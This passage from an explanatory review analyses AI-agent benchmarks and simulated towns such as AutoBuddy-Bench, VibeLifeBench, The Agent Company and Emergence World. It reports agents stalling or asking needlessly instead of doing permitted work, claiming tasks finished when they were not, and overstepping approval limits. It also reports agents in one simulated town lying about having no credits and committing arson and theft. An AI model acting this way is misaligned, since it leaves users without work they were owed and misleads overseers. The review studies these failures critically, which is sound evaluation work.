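| Basic | No | No | 1.80% | 7 | 3 |
| Planning | Yes | No | 3.06% | 17 | 0 |
| Skills | Yes | Yes | 0.90% | 5 | 0 |
| Combined, with MemGPT | Yes | Yes | 3.76% | 9 | 12 |

The rise from 1.80% to 3.06% fits the view that agents lacked information. A paragraph about keeping a calendar more than doubled the number of successful lessons, and it is hard to see how that paragraph could have given agents a drive they lacked. But the gain is only seven tasks, and it could be due to chance because the counts are so small and the runs weren't repeated. Missing instructions also can't be the whole explanation. The skill prompt told the agent to check its schedule, yet the score halved, and even the combined version failed more than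 96% of the time.

Reasoning also seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.54% when it replied directly and 3.78% when it reasoned step by step first, a difference of 18 tasks. An agent that works out what an announcement implies is more likely to check what is due. Overall, the evidence suggests that these models were unreliable at several separate steps, but it gives no particular reason to think that motivation was a problem. A more direct test would give every agent a correctly filled-in calendar and vary only whether the instructions mention the calendar.

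### Finding work in a simulated company

AutoBuddy-Bench tests the third ability more directly. In *AutoBuddy*, from November 2026, researchers at Microsoft put an agent in the position of an office worker whose tasks are scattered through emails, chats and business records. The agent isn't given a list of tasks, so it has to find the work its user owes to other people and then do it.

To generate the organisation, a language model first expands a short specification into a company profile. A program then creates employees with dated job histories, projects and access rights, followed by events such as experiments, payroll runs and business transactions. It stores these in a *temporal graph*, a network of linked records that can be queried as of any date. Finally, it turns the graph into mailboxes, chats, calendars, files and business systems, and a language model writes the documents.

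Code computes the correct outcome of each task from these records. In the paper's example, a laboratory has finished three training runs and only allows comparisons between runs that used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the engineer should recommend Run A. The agent can see the runs and the request for a decision, but the correct answer is not in the workspace.

The main results use a simulation of six months at one company, in which 44 employees have a total of 120 tasks. Of these, 54 require writing or updating a document, and 49 require changes in systems for customer support, sales, finance or personnel. The other 17 concern research jobs and staff numbers. The agent works in one employee's workspace on one date at a time, and there are 94 combinations of employee and date.

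The test scores finding tasks separately from doing them. The agent first reads the workspace and lists the tasks it identifies. A listed task counts as found if the agent cites the message containing the request. *Recall* is the share of the real tasks that the agent found. A listed item is a false alarm if it is a request that somebody has already answered, a colleague's work, or background material that contains no request.

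The agent then carries out each task it has correctly found, in a fresh session where it can change the workspace. A program grades the work without using a language model, by comparing the workspace before and after the session. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes. In a business system, every record named in the answer key must end in the required state, no unrelated record may change, and the agent must notify the requester by email. Document tasks earn partial credit, half of it for including the required facts.

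For $N$ tasks, the end-to-end score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,x_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the agent found task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $x_i$ is its score for carrying the task out. The result is roughly recall multiplied by the average execution score. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, found 94.7% of the tasks and averaged 0.739 on those, which gives 0.70.

The researchers ran 17 models three times each in the same harness. The table shows ten of them, including the best and the worst.

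| Model | Recall | False alarms per run | Execution score | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.947 | 12 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.975 | 53 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 7 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.941 | 74 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.853 | 48 | 0.697 | 0.592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 13 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.919 | 16 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
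| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.811 | 20 | 0.582 | 0.470 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.828 | 12 | 0.392 | 0.325 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.503 | 127 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

### Where models lose tasks

The weakest models fail many tasks because they never notice them. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked about 60 of the 120 tasks in each run, which accounts for 65% of the credit it lost. These were mostly isolated oversights. Across all models, four in five missed tasks fell on days when the agent found other work in the same workspace.

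Mid-scoring models find most of the work but often don't carry it out. Five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, made the required kind of change, such as sending an email or updating a record, for 72% to 78% of the tasks they had found. Stopping to ask a question or reporting that they were blocked accounted for between a quarter and a third of the credit they lost.

The five strongest models overlooked only three to nine tasks per run, and most of the credit they lost was for mistakes in doing the work. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had to report which jobs in an experiment had failed, and both identified the same two jobs with the correct reasons and exit codes. Claude Opus 5.5 emailed the answer and got full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol sent it by chat and got zero, because the request had mentioned that a colleague was still waiting for an email. GPT-5.6 Sol had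 left this detail out when it wrote the task down.

The Microsoft researchers conclude that recognising work and completing it are distinct capabilities. The results support this only in part. Precision, the share of listed tasks that weren't false alarms, correlated weakly with execution ($r = 0.27$), but recall, the share of real tasks that were listed, correlated fairly well with it ($r = 0.65$). Models that find more tasks also tend to do them better, though a model that finds nearly all of them may still complete few.

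GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. It found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh because it stopped in 41% of its attempts. Those stops lowered its score by about 0.33 points. If it had completed all of those tasks correctly, it would have scored about 0.87 and easily ranked first. The 0.87 is an upper limit, since some of those attempts would have gone wrong, but the gap shows how much the ranking depends on a model's readiness to act without asking.

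### What AutoBuddy-Bench leaves out

AutoBuddy's harness instructs the model to search the workspace for tasks, so the agent never has to decide to look. This may be the main reason AutoBuddy's recall is so much higher than StuLife's initiative scores, although its models are also newer. Each task also begins with a written request, which the agent has to recognise among old and irrelevant messages. This is a weaker form of noticing an obligation than seeing that a contract is about to expire when nobody has mentioned it.

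The researchers also use the answer key to narrow the search, limiting the messages the agent considers to a period set by the dates of the real tasks. Every workspace in the test contains at least one task, so an agent is never right to conclude that there is nothing to do.

Although the paper is about always-on agents, each test starts with an empty task list, and the agent searches the workspace only once. AutoBuddy can reopen recurring tasks and ask the user to confirm that a task is finished, but these features have no effect in these tests. The main results also come from one generated company and one harness. Business-system tasks made up about 40% of the work but accounted for around half of the credit the strongest models lost, and another company might have fewer of them. The three runs per model measure only how much each model's results vary within this company.

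### A world that changes without notice

*VibeLifeBench*, published in August 2026 by a team at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and the firm Evolvent AI, tests whether an agent keeps checking on its work. It has 200 tasks from everyday life, such as planning a trip, pursuing a rental dispute or preparing for an exam. A typical task covers 29 simulated days and includes 36 scripted events and seven simulated services, such as email, a calendar and a flight-booking site.

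Most events send the agent a message, which gives it a turn to act. One event in five is a *mutation*, which changes the simulated world without sending a message. For example, a flight may be delayed, or an airline may switch aircraft. The agent doesn't get a turn when this happens, so it can discover the change only by checking the booking again on a later turn.

In one task, the agent helps a woman in Shanghai take her parents to Japan. Her mother's passport expires too soon under the simulated entry rules. The agent has access to both the expiry date and the rule, but nobody tells it about the problem. It should raise the problem before anyone chooses flights. This task requires a stronger form of the third ability than AutoBuddy-Bench does, because no message contains the request.

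The 200 tasks have 12,261 checks. A program examines the bookings, files, emails and replies the agent leaves behind, then scores the agent from 0 to 100 by the share of checks it passes, weighted by importance. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of seven models, averaging 32.5 over three runs, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last with 21.1. An agent earns credit for each check it passes, so these scores are not percentages of tasks finished.

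The models passed between 16.0% and 33.6% of the checks related to proactivity. These figures are approximate because the researchers categorized the checks by keywords in their names. All seven models also did worse later in the timeline. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks on individual stages in the first third and 37.7% in the last third. But tasks that covered more simulated days were no harder overall, which suggests that the difficulty comes from keeping track of a developing situation rather than from the number of days.

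Missing instructions explain less of the failure in the Japan task than in StuLife, because the agent's files include instructions to read everything at the start of each stage, to check the current state before relying on it, and to raise unstated constraints early. Agents still failed to choose new seats after the aircraft changed, and they didn't raise the passport problem before flights were chosen.

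The low scores reflect record-keeping as well as initiative. Many checks require a lasting record in a particular form, such as a running total of expenses, and every model fails nearly all of these record checks. An agent that noticed a delay and mentioned it in a reply could still lose credit for not writing it in the right file. The paper also doesn't report a score for an agent that does nothing, so it isn't clear how many points agents earn just by not breaking rules.

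### Acting when one should ask or wait

A test that rewards only action would favour an agent that books, cancels and sends things at the slightest hint. Whether an agent should act or ask first depends on how sure it is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let $q$ be the probability that the user wants the action, $c$ the cost of an unwanted action and $a$ the cost of interrupting the user with a question. If the answer to the question would settle the matter, acting at once is better only when

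$$(1-q)\,c < a.$$

If an unwanted booking is twenty times as bad for the user as a question, the agent should be more than 95% sure before it books without asking. It can be much less sure before adding a calendar note that the user can easily delete.

StuLife's Proactive Initiative Score doesn't penalise unwanted action, because it covers only tasks in which something is due. StuGPA penalises it slightly, since six of its 100 points are for personal responsibility and an unused library seat reduces these.

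AutoBuddy-Bench counts false alarms, but they don't lower the end-to-end score. The agent carries out only the listed tasks that match real ones, so the benchmark doesn't test what it would have done with the rest. Of the finished requests each model listed, Grok 4.7 treated 88% as still open and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 99%, yet they ranked fourth and sixth. In a real office, an agent that acted on such a list might send a customer the same invoice twice. Scoring is stricter once a task has begun, since an agent fails a business-system task if it changes an unrelated record.

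In AutoBuddy-Bench, on the other hand, an agent can lose marks by asking. The researchers authorised all changes in advance, and the agent gets a single session for each task, so it can't get a reply and try again. One day, an employee received two requests about invoices from the same colleague. An email asked for every unsent invoice of at least 1,500 to go out, whatever its due date. A chat message asked for the unsent invoices that were past their due date. GPT-6 Luna misread these as conflicting versions of one rule, asked which applied and sent nothing. It could have carried out both requests, and it scored zero on both tasks. But if an agent really doesn't know which customers to bill, most employers would probably want it to ask a short question.

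VibeLifeBench gives agents explicit limits, which brings it closer to the trade-off in the formula. In the Japan task, the agent may make refundable bookings within the budget on its own. It must ask before changing a confirmed booking or making a single payment above 5,000 yuan, and it may never exceed the total budget of 60,000 yuan or make a medical decision. Sometimes the agent should wait. If it learns that a rail pass is cheaper at the destination, it should do nothing. If a typhoon is only possible, it should keep watching, and once the forecast is firm, it should propose a new route and wait for approval.

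The models passed only 17.8% to 34.8% of the checks on these limits. An agent can fail such a check by overstepping a limit, but also by not requesting an approval it needs or not recording one. In the Japan task, a fraudulent email demanded a fee for a faster visa. The agents did not refuse in any run, but they may have ignored the email rather than paid.

An agent can also do the right thing without permission. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test that scores approval separately from the task's outcome. In an example based on it, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder. An agent that adds a useful session at a convenient time without asking has produced a good result but broken the rule, which a check of the final calendar alone would miss.

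In *PM-Bench*, recurring "heartbeat" prompts led agents to monitor their surroundings more and to catch more of the actions that were due, but often also to take actions that weren't. A to-do list mainly helped agents keep track of their intentions and act more precisely. The best aid varied by model, since a prompt that helps a passive model can make an active one do too much.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests whether personal agents distinguish between proposals the user has accepted and proposals the user has never acknowledged. It counts carrying out an unaccepted proposal without confirmation as an error. An agent that made the distinction perfectly would carry out every accepted proposal and no unacknowledged ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. With a DeepSeek model, the difference was 17 points for the agent program Hermes and 3 points for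 another, OpenJarvis. With a Qwen model, it was 10 points for Hermes, while OpenJarvis was slightly more likely to carry out unacknowledged proposals than accepted ones.

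## Simulated colleagues, users and populations

An agent that asks questions before it acts needs someone to answer them. StuLife's agent can email a professor but can't receive a reply, and AutoBuddy-Bench sets its simulated colleagues' messages before the test begins. In other simulated worlds, a language model plays some of the characters while the test runs. These characters can be colleagues who hold information, users who make requests, or members of a population whose behaviour the study measures.

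| Role | What the character does | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Answers when the agent asks | The facts, and which of them the colleague gives only on request |
| User | Makes a request and reacts to the agent's work | How much people reveal, how clearly they write and how they respond to mistakes |
| Population | Lives among other characters | Whichever feature of group behaviour the researchers report |

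A simulated finance director doesn't have to write like a real one, as long as the figures are right. A simulated customer has to behave more realistically, because a customer who puts every detail into the first message makes the agent's job easier. How realistic a simulated population must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Simulated pupils have to make the mistakes that real learners make, but a study of how AI agents treat one another doesn't need characters who resemble people.

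### A software company with colleagues to ask

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a fictional software start-up and wrote 175 tasks for agents to do there. The company's internal websites run on four open-source programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents and spreadsheets, Plane for tracking work, and RocketChat for messages. Researchers can run all four on their own machines and reset them to the same starting data. The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line.

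Xu and colleagues chose the work by searching the US Department of Labor's database of occupations for common, well-paid jobs that need little physical labour. They settled on 69 tasks in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours making the tasks. They confirmed that a person could finish every task but didn't record how well people do, so the agents' scores have no human baseline.

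Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the 17 colleagues on the staff list, each of whom has a role, responsibilities and projects. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. It must ask both when they are free, find the day that suits them both, and then propose a time to each.

Designers divided each task into checkpoints worth different numbers of points. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, but Xu and colleagues also report a score with partial credit:

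$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

$S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 for a complete task and 0 otherwise. In one project-management task, the agent moved unfinished work to the next period and notified the people responsible, but it failed to run a code report and never wrote the summary. It earned 4 of 8 points, for a score of 0.25.

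### A tax form and a finance director

In one finance task, the agent has to fill in part of Form 6765, a US tax form. It downloads the company's accounts from ownCloud, finds the research wages on its own computer and reads the official instructions. Two of the form's 16 questions are ambiguous, and the agent should ask David Wong, the finance director, about them on RocketChat. Correct answers to all 16 questions are worth 5 points, and contacting Wong is worth 3.

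| What the agent does | Points | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Wong and answers everything correctly | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Guesses the ambiguous answers correctly without asking | 5 of 8 | 0.31 |
| Asks Wong but gets another answer wrong | 3 of 8 | 0.19 |

The last row assumes that 15 correct answers earn no partial credit. The scoring penalises a lucky guess, which makes sense for a tax return that somebody else is responsible for. But the task description tells the agent to contact the finance director about ambiguous questions, so the agent has to recognise ambiguity but doesn't have to work out who would know the answer.

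Agents sometimes fail at communicating with simulated colleagues. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without writing to her. Another agent couldn't find the right person, so it gave a different user that person's name.

In the conversation about Chen Xinyi, the simulated colleague Alex also mistakenly said that she worked on the frontend team, but the staff list gives her job as human resources manager. The mistake was harmless because the agent only needed her name. If the agent had needed a frontend engineer, it could have lost points for believing Alex. Xu and colleagues examined an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found a problem in only one run, so mistakes that change the result are probably rare.

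### How much the interface costs

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the published results, which cover models up to early 2025. It completed 30.3% of the tasks, with an average partial-credit score of 39.3%, at about $4 per task. Based on the scoring formula, it earned about 48% of all available points but only about 26% of the points on tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were not near misses. It completed one of the 12 finance tasks.

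| Model | All tasks completed | Tasks using GitLab | Plane | RocketChat | ownCloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 33.8% | 41.2% | 29.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 23.9% | 41.2% | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 31.0% | 41.2% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

Of the two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on RocketChat tasks as it did overall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better. These results don't support Xu and colleagues' interpretation of low RocketChat scores as evidence that models lack communication skills. Every model did much worse on tasks that used ownCloud, where a welcome message covered the page and agents with a text-based browser often couldn't close it.

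Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because the same model played the colleagues and judged parts of 51 tasks. When it was the agent being tested, it sometimes talked to itself and graded its own work. The results don't show whether this raised its score.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) replaces the browser with tools that carry out each operation directly. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for describing tools to language models. Its version of the company has 18,505 tools, 16,837 of which control Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The agent can't read so many descriptions at once, so it gets one function that searches for tools and another that runs them. RocketChat has 520 tools, including one for messaging a room and a similar one for messaging an individual.

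The researchers tested six models on the original company's tasks. When they supplied a small set of suitable tools for each task, performance was on average 13.79 points higher than with the browser, and the cost was 54% lower. When agents had to search for the tools themselves, the gain was 5.39 points. The smaller gain is the fairer measure of the interface, because agents given hand-picked tools can also infer from them how to do the task. GPT-5 did almost as well with search as with the hand-picked tools.

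Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a resource, and seven complex ones, such as repairing a broken web application. Even the strongest models, with better tools, failed almost completely on the complex tasks. They misidentified the fault, gave up after one solution failed, or carried out only part of a solution.

### People and simulated users on the same tasks

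The best evidence on simulated users comes from customer service. In $\tau$-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. Two research teams gave the customer's instructions to people instead.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with four models trained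 to imitate users or behave like people, apparently because those models had trouble following the instructions.

The conversations show why simulated customers are easier to serve. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, while GPT-4o was polite in 49%.

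Unrealistic manners don't always produce unrealistic success rates, however. Both teams compared outcomes with a form of *expected calibration error*, which groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps between the two success rates:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of tasks or conversations at that level. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. But its communication style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 87.4. A simulated customer can therefore communicate very differently from a person and still give a fairly good estimate of the agent's success rate.

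Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and put less information into its opening messages, as people do, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. It expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did.

### Which people the simulation represents

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for each of eight groups and 22 for a ninth, and gave each person four of 18 shopping tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% with simulated customers.

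The 50% average follows from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran every shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The overall difference of about five points is therefore weak evidence about simulated customers in general.

The results by difficulty are more informative. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the selected tasks were probably easier than they looked, and a second round of simulated runs would also have produced some successes.

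Luck of this kind explains less of the result on moderately difficult tasks, which had a 60% success rate in simulation but only 39% with people. The average for all 115 shopping tasks was about 68%, so tasks selected for a 60% success rate should, if anything, do slightly better in a second round. This is better evidence that simulated customers make such tasks too easy, although it comes from only three tasks.

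The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American participants who reported speaking mostly Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black American participants who reported speaking mostly African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences among young adults in the four countries were not significant. A single simulated customer can't represent both dialect groups, even if it matches their average.

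Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each type. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures might fix the agent's database errors but never train it to handle a customer who misreads the instructions.

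The people in both studies were also playing customers. They worked from a card describing what the customer wanted and had no money at stake, so their mistakes may differ from those of real customers. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant seemed to play the role and answer the survey properly, which may have removed some of the confusion that agents meet in practice. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), an earlier comparison of the conversations themselves, also found consistent differences between people and simulated users.

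Simulated users are even less reliable as judges of service. After reading the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants had, by 55% of the scale's length. Participants also considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that $\tau$-bench's own checking program had marked as failures. In some of these, the agent probably found a reasonable solution that the designers hadn't foreseen, but a customer can also leave satisfied without noticing that the agent has changed the wrong record.

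These findings are a reason for caution about simulated offices, though they don't transfer directly to a setting where the agent asks the questions and a colleague answers them. If David Wong replies at once, in full and in a good mood, the tax form task tests whether the agent thinks to ask him, but not whether it can get an answer from a busy finance director.

### Smallville and the standard of believability

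Smallville, the Stanford town from *Generative Agents* (2023), was meant to produce believable behaviour. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design as a stream of memories, an importance score for each memory and repeated reflection. Each agent also makes plans.

Suppose an agent called Ana sees her classmate Ben in the library on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening, and her memory stream records each meeting. Reflection combines these otherwise separate records into a broader conclusion, such as "Ben is working hard for the exam", which is added to the stream as a new memory. Planning helps Ana act on that conclusion, and on Thursday she plans to invite Ben to a study group. His reply becomes another memory that later reflections can build on.

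Believability is a weak standard for a simulated population, because many incompatible stories about a town would be plausible and at most one matches what real people would have done. A stricter method compares each simulated person with a real one. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study that based agents on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents matched the participants' survey answers about 85% as consistently as the participants matched their own answers when asked again later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would match about 68%. This result only covers individuals answering questions, and a town also depends on how people affect one another.

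### Five towns of ten agents

Akkil and colleagues want to know what happens when companies leave AI agents running together for weeks. Because they are studying the agents themselves, the agents don't have to behave like people. Their simulated town, Emergence World, has more than 40 places, over 120 tools, and live news and weather. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships.

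Agents in the town constantly lose energy and have to spend credits to recharge it. They earn credits by presenting their achievements and winning votes from the other agents. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or if the others vote to remove it. Agents can also propose laws, new tools and new residents, and a proposal passes with 70% support.

Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns for up to 15 days, each starting with the same ten roles, rules and resources. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime counts below include punches, thefts and arson, and come from the developers' own article, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

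| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

Grok's town died out in about four days, after a wave of violence that began within hours. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected the actions they needed to survive and all died within a week. The mixed town lost seven of its ten agents.

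Claude's town looks the most orderly in the crime column, but its agents repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's accounts showed they had unspent credits. Akkil and colleagues count each message separately, so one lie to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and the 18 cases represent fewer separate incidents.

Claude's agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Akkil and colleagues describe as rubber-stamping. The voting rules may explain part of this, because the proposer's support counts automatically and a proposal passes as soon as six more agents vote for it. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, about 5.7 per proposal. Up to three agents could have opposed a typical proposal without voting.

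The crime counts are also hard to interpret, because the agents' instructions both discourage and encourage crime. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime, to be used only if the character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's instructions include creating conflict through "physical confrontations". A model that commits many crimes may be disregarding the rules or closely following its assigned role.

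### What one published run can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each type of town several times but don't say how many, and they report figures from only one representative run of each. They state that the general pattern was the same in every run, though the numbers varied, and that they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

Each town of ten agents is a single observation because the agents' results are not independent. If Flora burns down the library, for example, every agent loses it. Even if Claude's and Grok's towns each had a 50% chance of dying out, one run of each would show Claude's surviving and Grok's dying out a quarter of the time.

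More runs would settle this quickly. If a town dies out in all $n$ independent runs, the lowest probability of collapse compatible with that result at the 95% level is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 5% after one run and 55% after five. The unpublished runs could therefore make the difference between Claude and Grok convincing, but only if readers knew how many there were and how each one ended.

A single run shows that ten agents running on one model can spend 15 days passing laws without any assaults, and that ten agents on another can all die within a week. It can't show how often either would happen, or which feature of the model was responsible. For most of the companies, the models tested were the smaller, cheaper versions, so the results don't describe those companies' best models.

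The claim that the towns settled into distinct types of society depends partly on how they were labelled. Akkil and colleagues define collapse as fewer than half of the agents remaining active before the simulation ends. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but Akkil and colleagues apply the label only to Grok's. They label GPT-5-mini's town "dysfunction", although their definition of that category requires an intact population. They also suggest that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed restraint, while Emergence AI gives the simpler explanation that seven of the agents had died.

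Emergence AI's most ambitious conclusion is that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. It bases this on agents running on Claude, which committed crimes in the mixed town but none in the all-Claude town. The evidence is three actions by one agent, Kade, out of 4,122. After Flora, an agent running on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Retaliation against Flora explains this at least as well as adoption of the town's norms.

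Chance could also explain why Kade did nothing similar in the all-Claude town, where it took 1,826 actions. At the mixed town's rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, Kade would commit 1.3 violations there on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The real probability of none is higher because all three violations were part of one quarrel and so were not independent.

Grok's agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours may have restrained them. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, and none was a conflict mediator, so the Grok agents in the two towns differed in their roles as well as their neighbours.

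### The case for a laboratory

Emergence AI compares most agent tests to exams, in which an agent gets one task in a clean environment and a score after minutes or hours. The company argues that these tests can't reveal alliances, changing laws, slow drift in behaviour or the influence of one company's agents on another's, because these appear only when many agents share a world for a long time. It presents Emergence World as a laboratory where researchers can change one condition and observe the effects, or introduce a shock such as a shortage or a deceptive agent.

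Akkil and colleagues also object to ranking societies by a single number, and use eleven indicators instead. Their results give this objection some support. Claude's town ranks first for lack of crime and last for honesty, so a ranking by either measure alone would be misleading.

This is a good argument for building such worlds, but a laboratory needs repetition and controls as much as a benchmark does. Akkil and colleagues suggest, for example, that the first week of a run may predict how it ends, but they noticed this in five towns whose endings they already knew. To test it, they would have to start many new towns, write down a prediction for each after a week, and then let them run to the end.

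Emergence AI concludes that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning controls that have been proven mathematically to be impossible for an agent to get around. The study didn't compare towns with and without such controls. The platform's software already blocks some actions, such as voting away from the town hall, but it leaves arson available and only labels it a crime. Running the same town without the arson tool would be a simple first test of what hard limits achieve.

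Researchers could test Kade's case in a similar way if the mixed town had saved states like those of MiniCorp's market. They could restart the town many times from the day before the second fire at Kade's home and include the fire in only half of the runs. Retaliation would be the better explanation if Kade stole only after the fire, while the influence of its neighbours would become more plausible if it stole about as often without the fire.

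## What the scores measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. A score can lack it by leaving out part of that ability, or by rising and falling for unrelated reasons. A typing test, for example, is a poor measure of writing skill because it ignores the quality of the prose and depends on finger speed. Scores from simulated worlds are prone to the same problem because designers name them after broad abilities, such as memory or initiative, but calculate them from narrow events, such as whether a seat was used.

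LTRR stands for "Long-Term Retention Rate" in the StuLife paper and "Long-Term Task Completion Rate" on the project's website. PIS stands for "Proactive Initiative Score" in the paper and "Proactive Interaction Score" on the website. The website's name for LTRR is more accurate, because agents in the standard test have no memory to retain anything in.

### The parts of StuGPA

StuGPA is StuLife's overall mark out of 100. Cai and colleagues intend it to reflect academic and personal development as a real university would assess them, and they base their headline result on it: GPT-5, the best model they tested, scored 17.90. The mark has three parts:

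- Exams count for 50 points, in proportion to the share of questions answered correctly.
- Attendance counts for 30 points. An agent gets credit for being in class, whether or not it answers the question there.
- Daily life counts for 20 points, of which 8 are for advisor tasks, 6 for club tasks and 6 for personal responsibility.

Cai and colleagues publish the exam results but not the scores for attendance and daily life. Subtracting half the exam percentage from StuGPA gives each model's combined points for the two.

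| | Exam accuracy | Exam points (of 50) | Other points (of 50) | StuGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.88% | 8.44 | 9.46 | 17.90 |
| Grok 4 | 18.75% | 9.38 | 8.01 | 17.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.50% | 8.75 | 7.55 | 16.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.88% | 8.44 | 7.59 | 16.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.13% | 9.06 | 5.19 | 14.25 |
| QwQ-32B | 16.88% | 8.44 | 4.77 | 13.21 |
| Qwen3-32B, replying directly | 13.13% | 6.56 | 0.80 | 7.36 |
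| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.63% | 5.31 | 0.50 | 5.81 |
| Students | 82.50% | 41.25 | 43.99 | 85.24 |

GPT-5, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B each answered 27 of the 160 exam questions correctly, but their StuGPAs range from 13.21 to 17.90. Exams make up half of the available points but account for much less than half of the differences between models. Across all 14 model configurations, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for exam points and about 2.8 for the other points. The ranking therefore depends mostly on attendance and daily life, which have no published breakdown.

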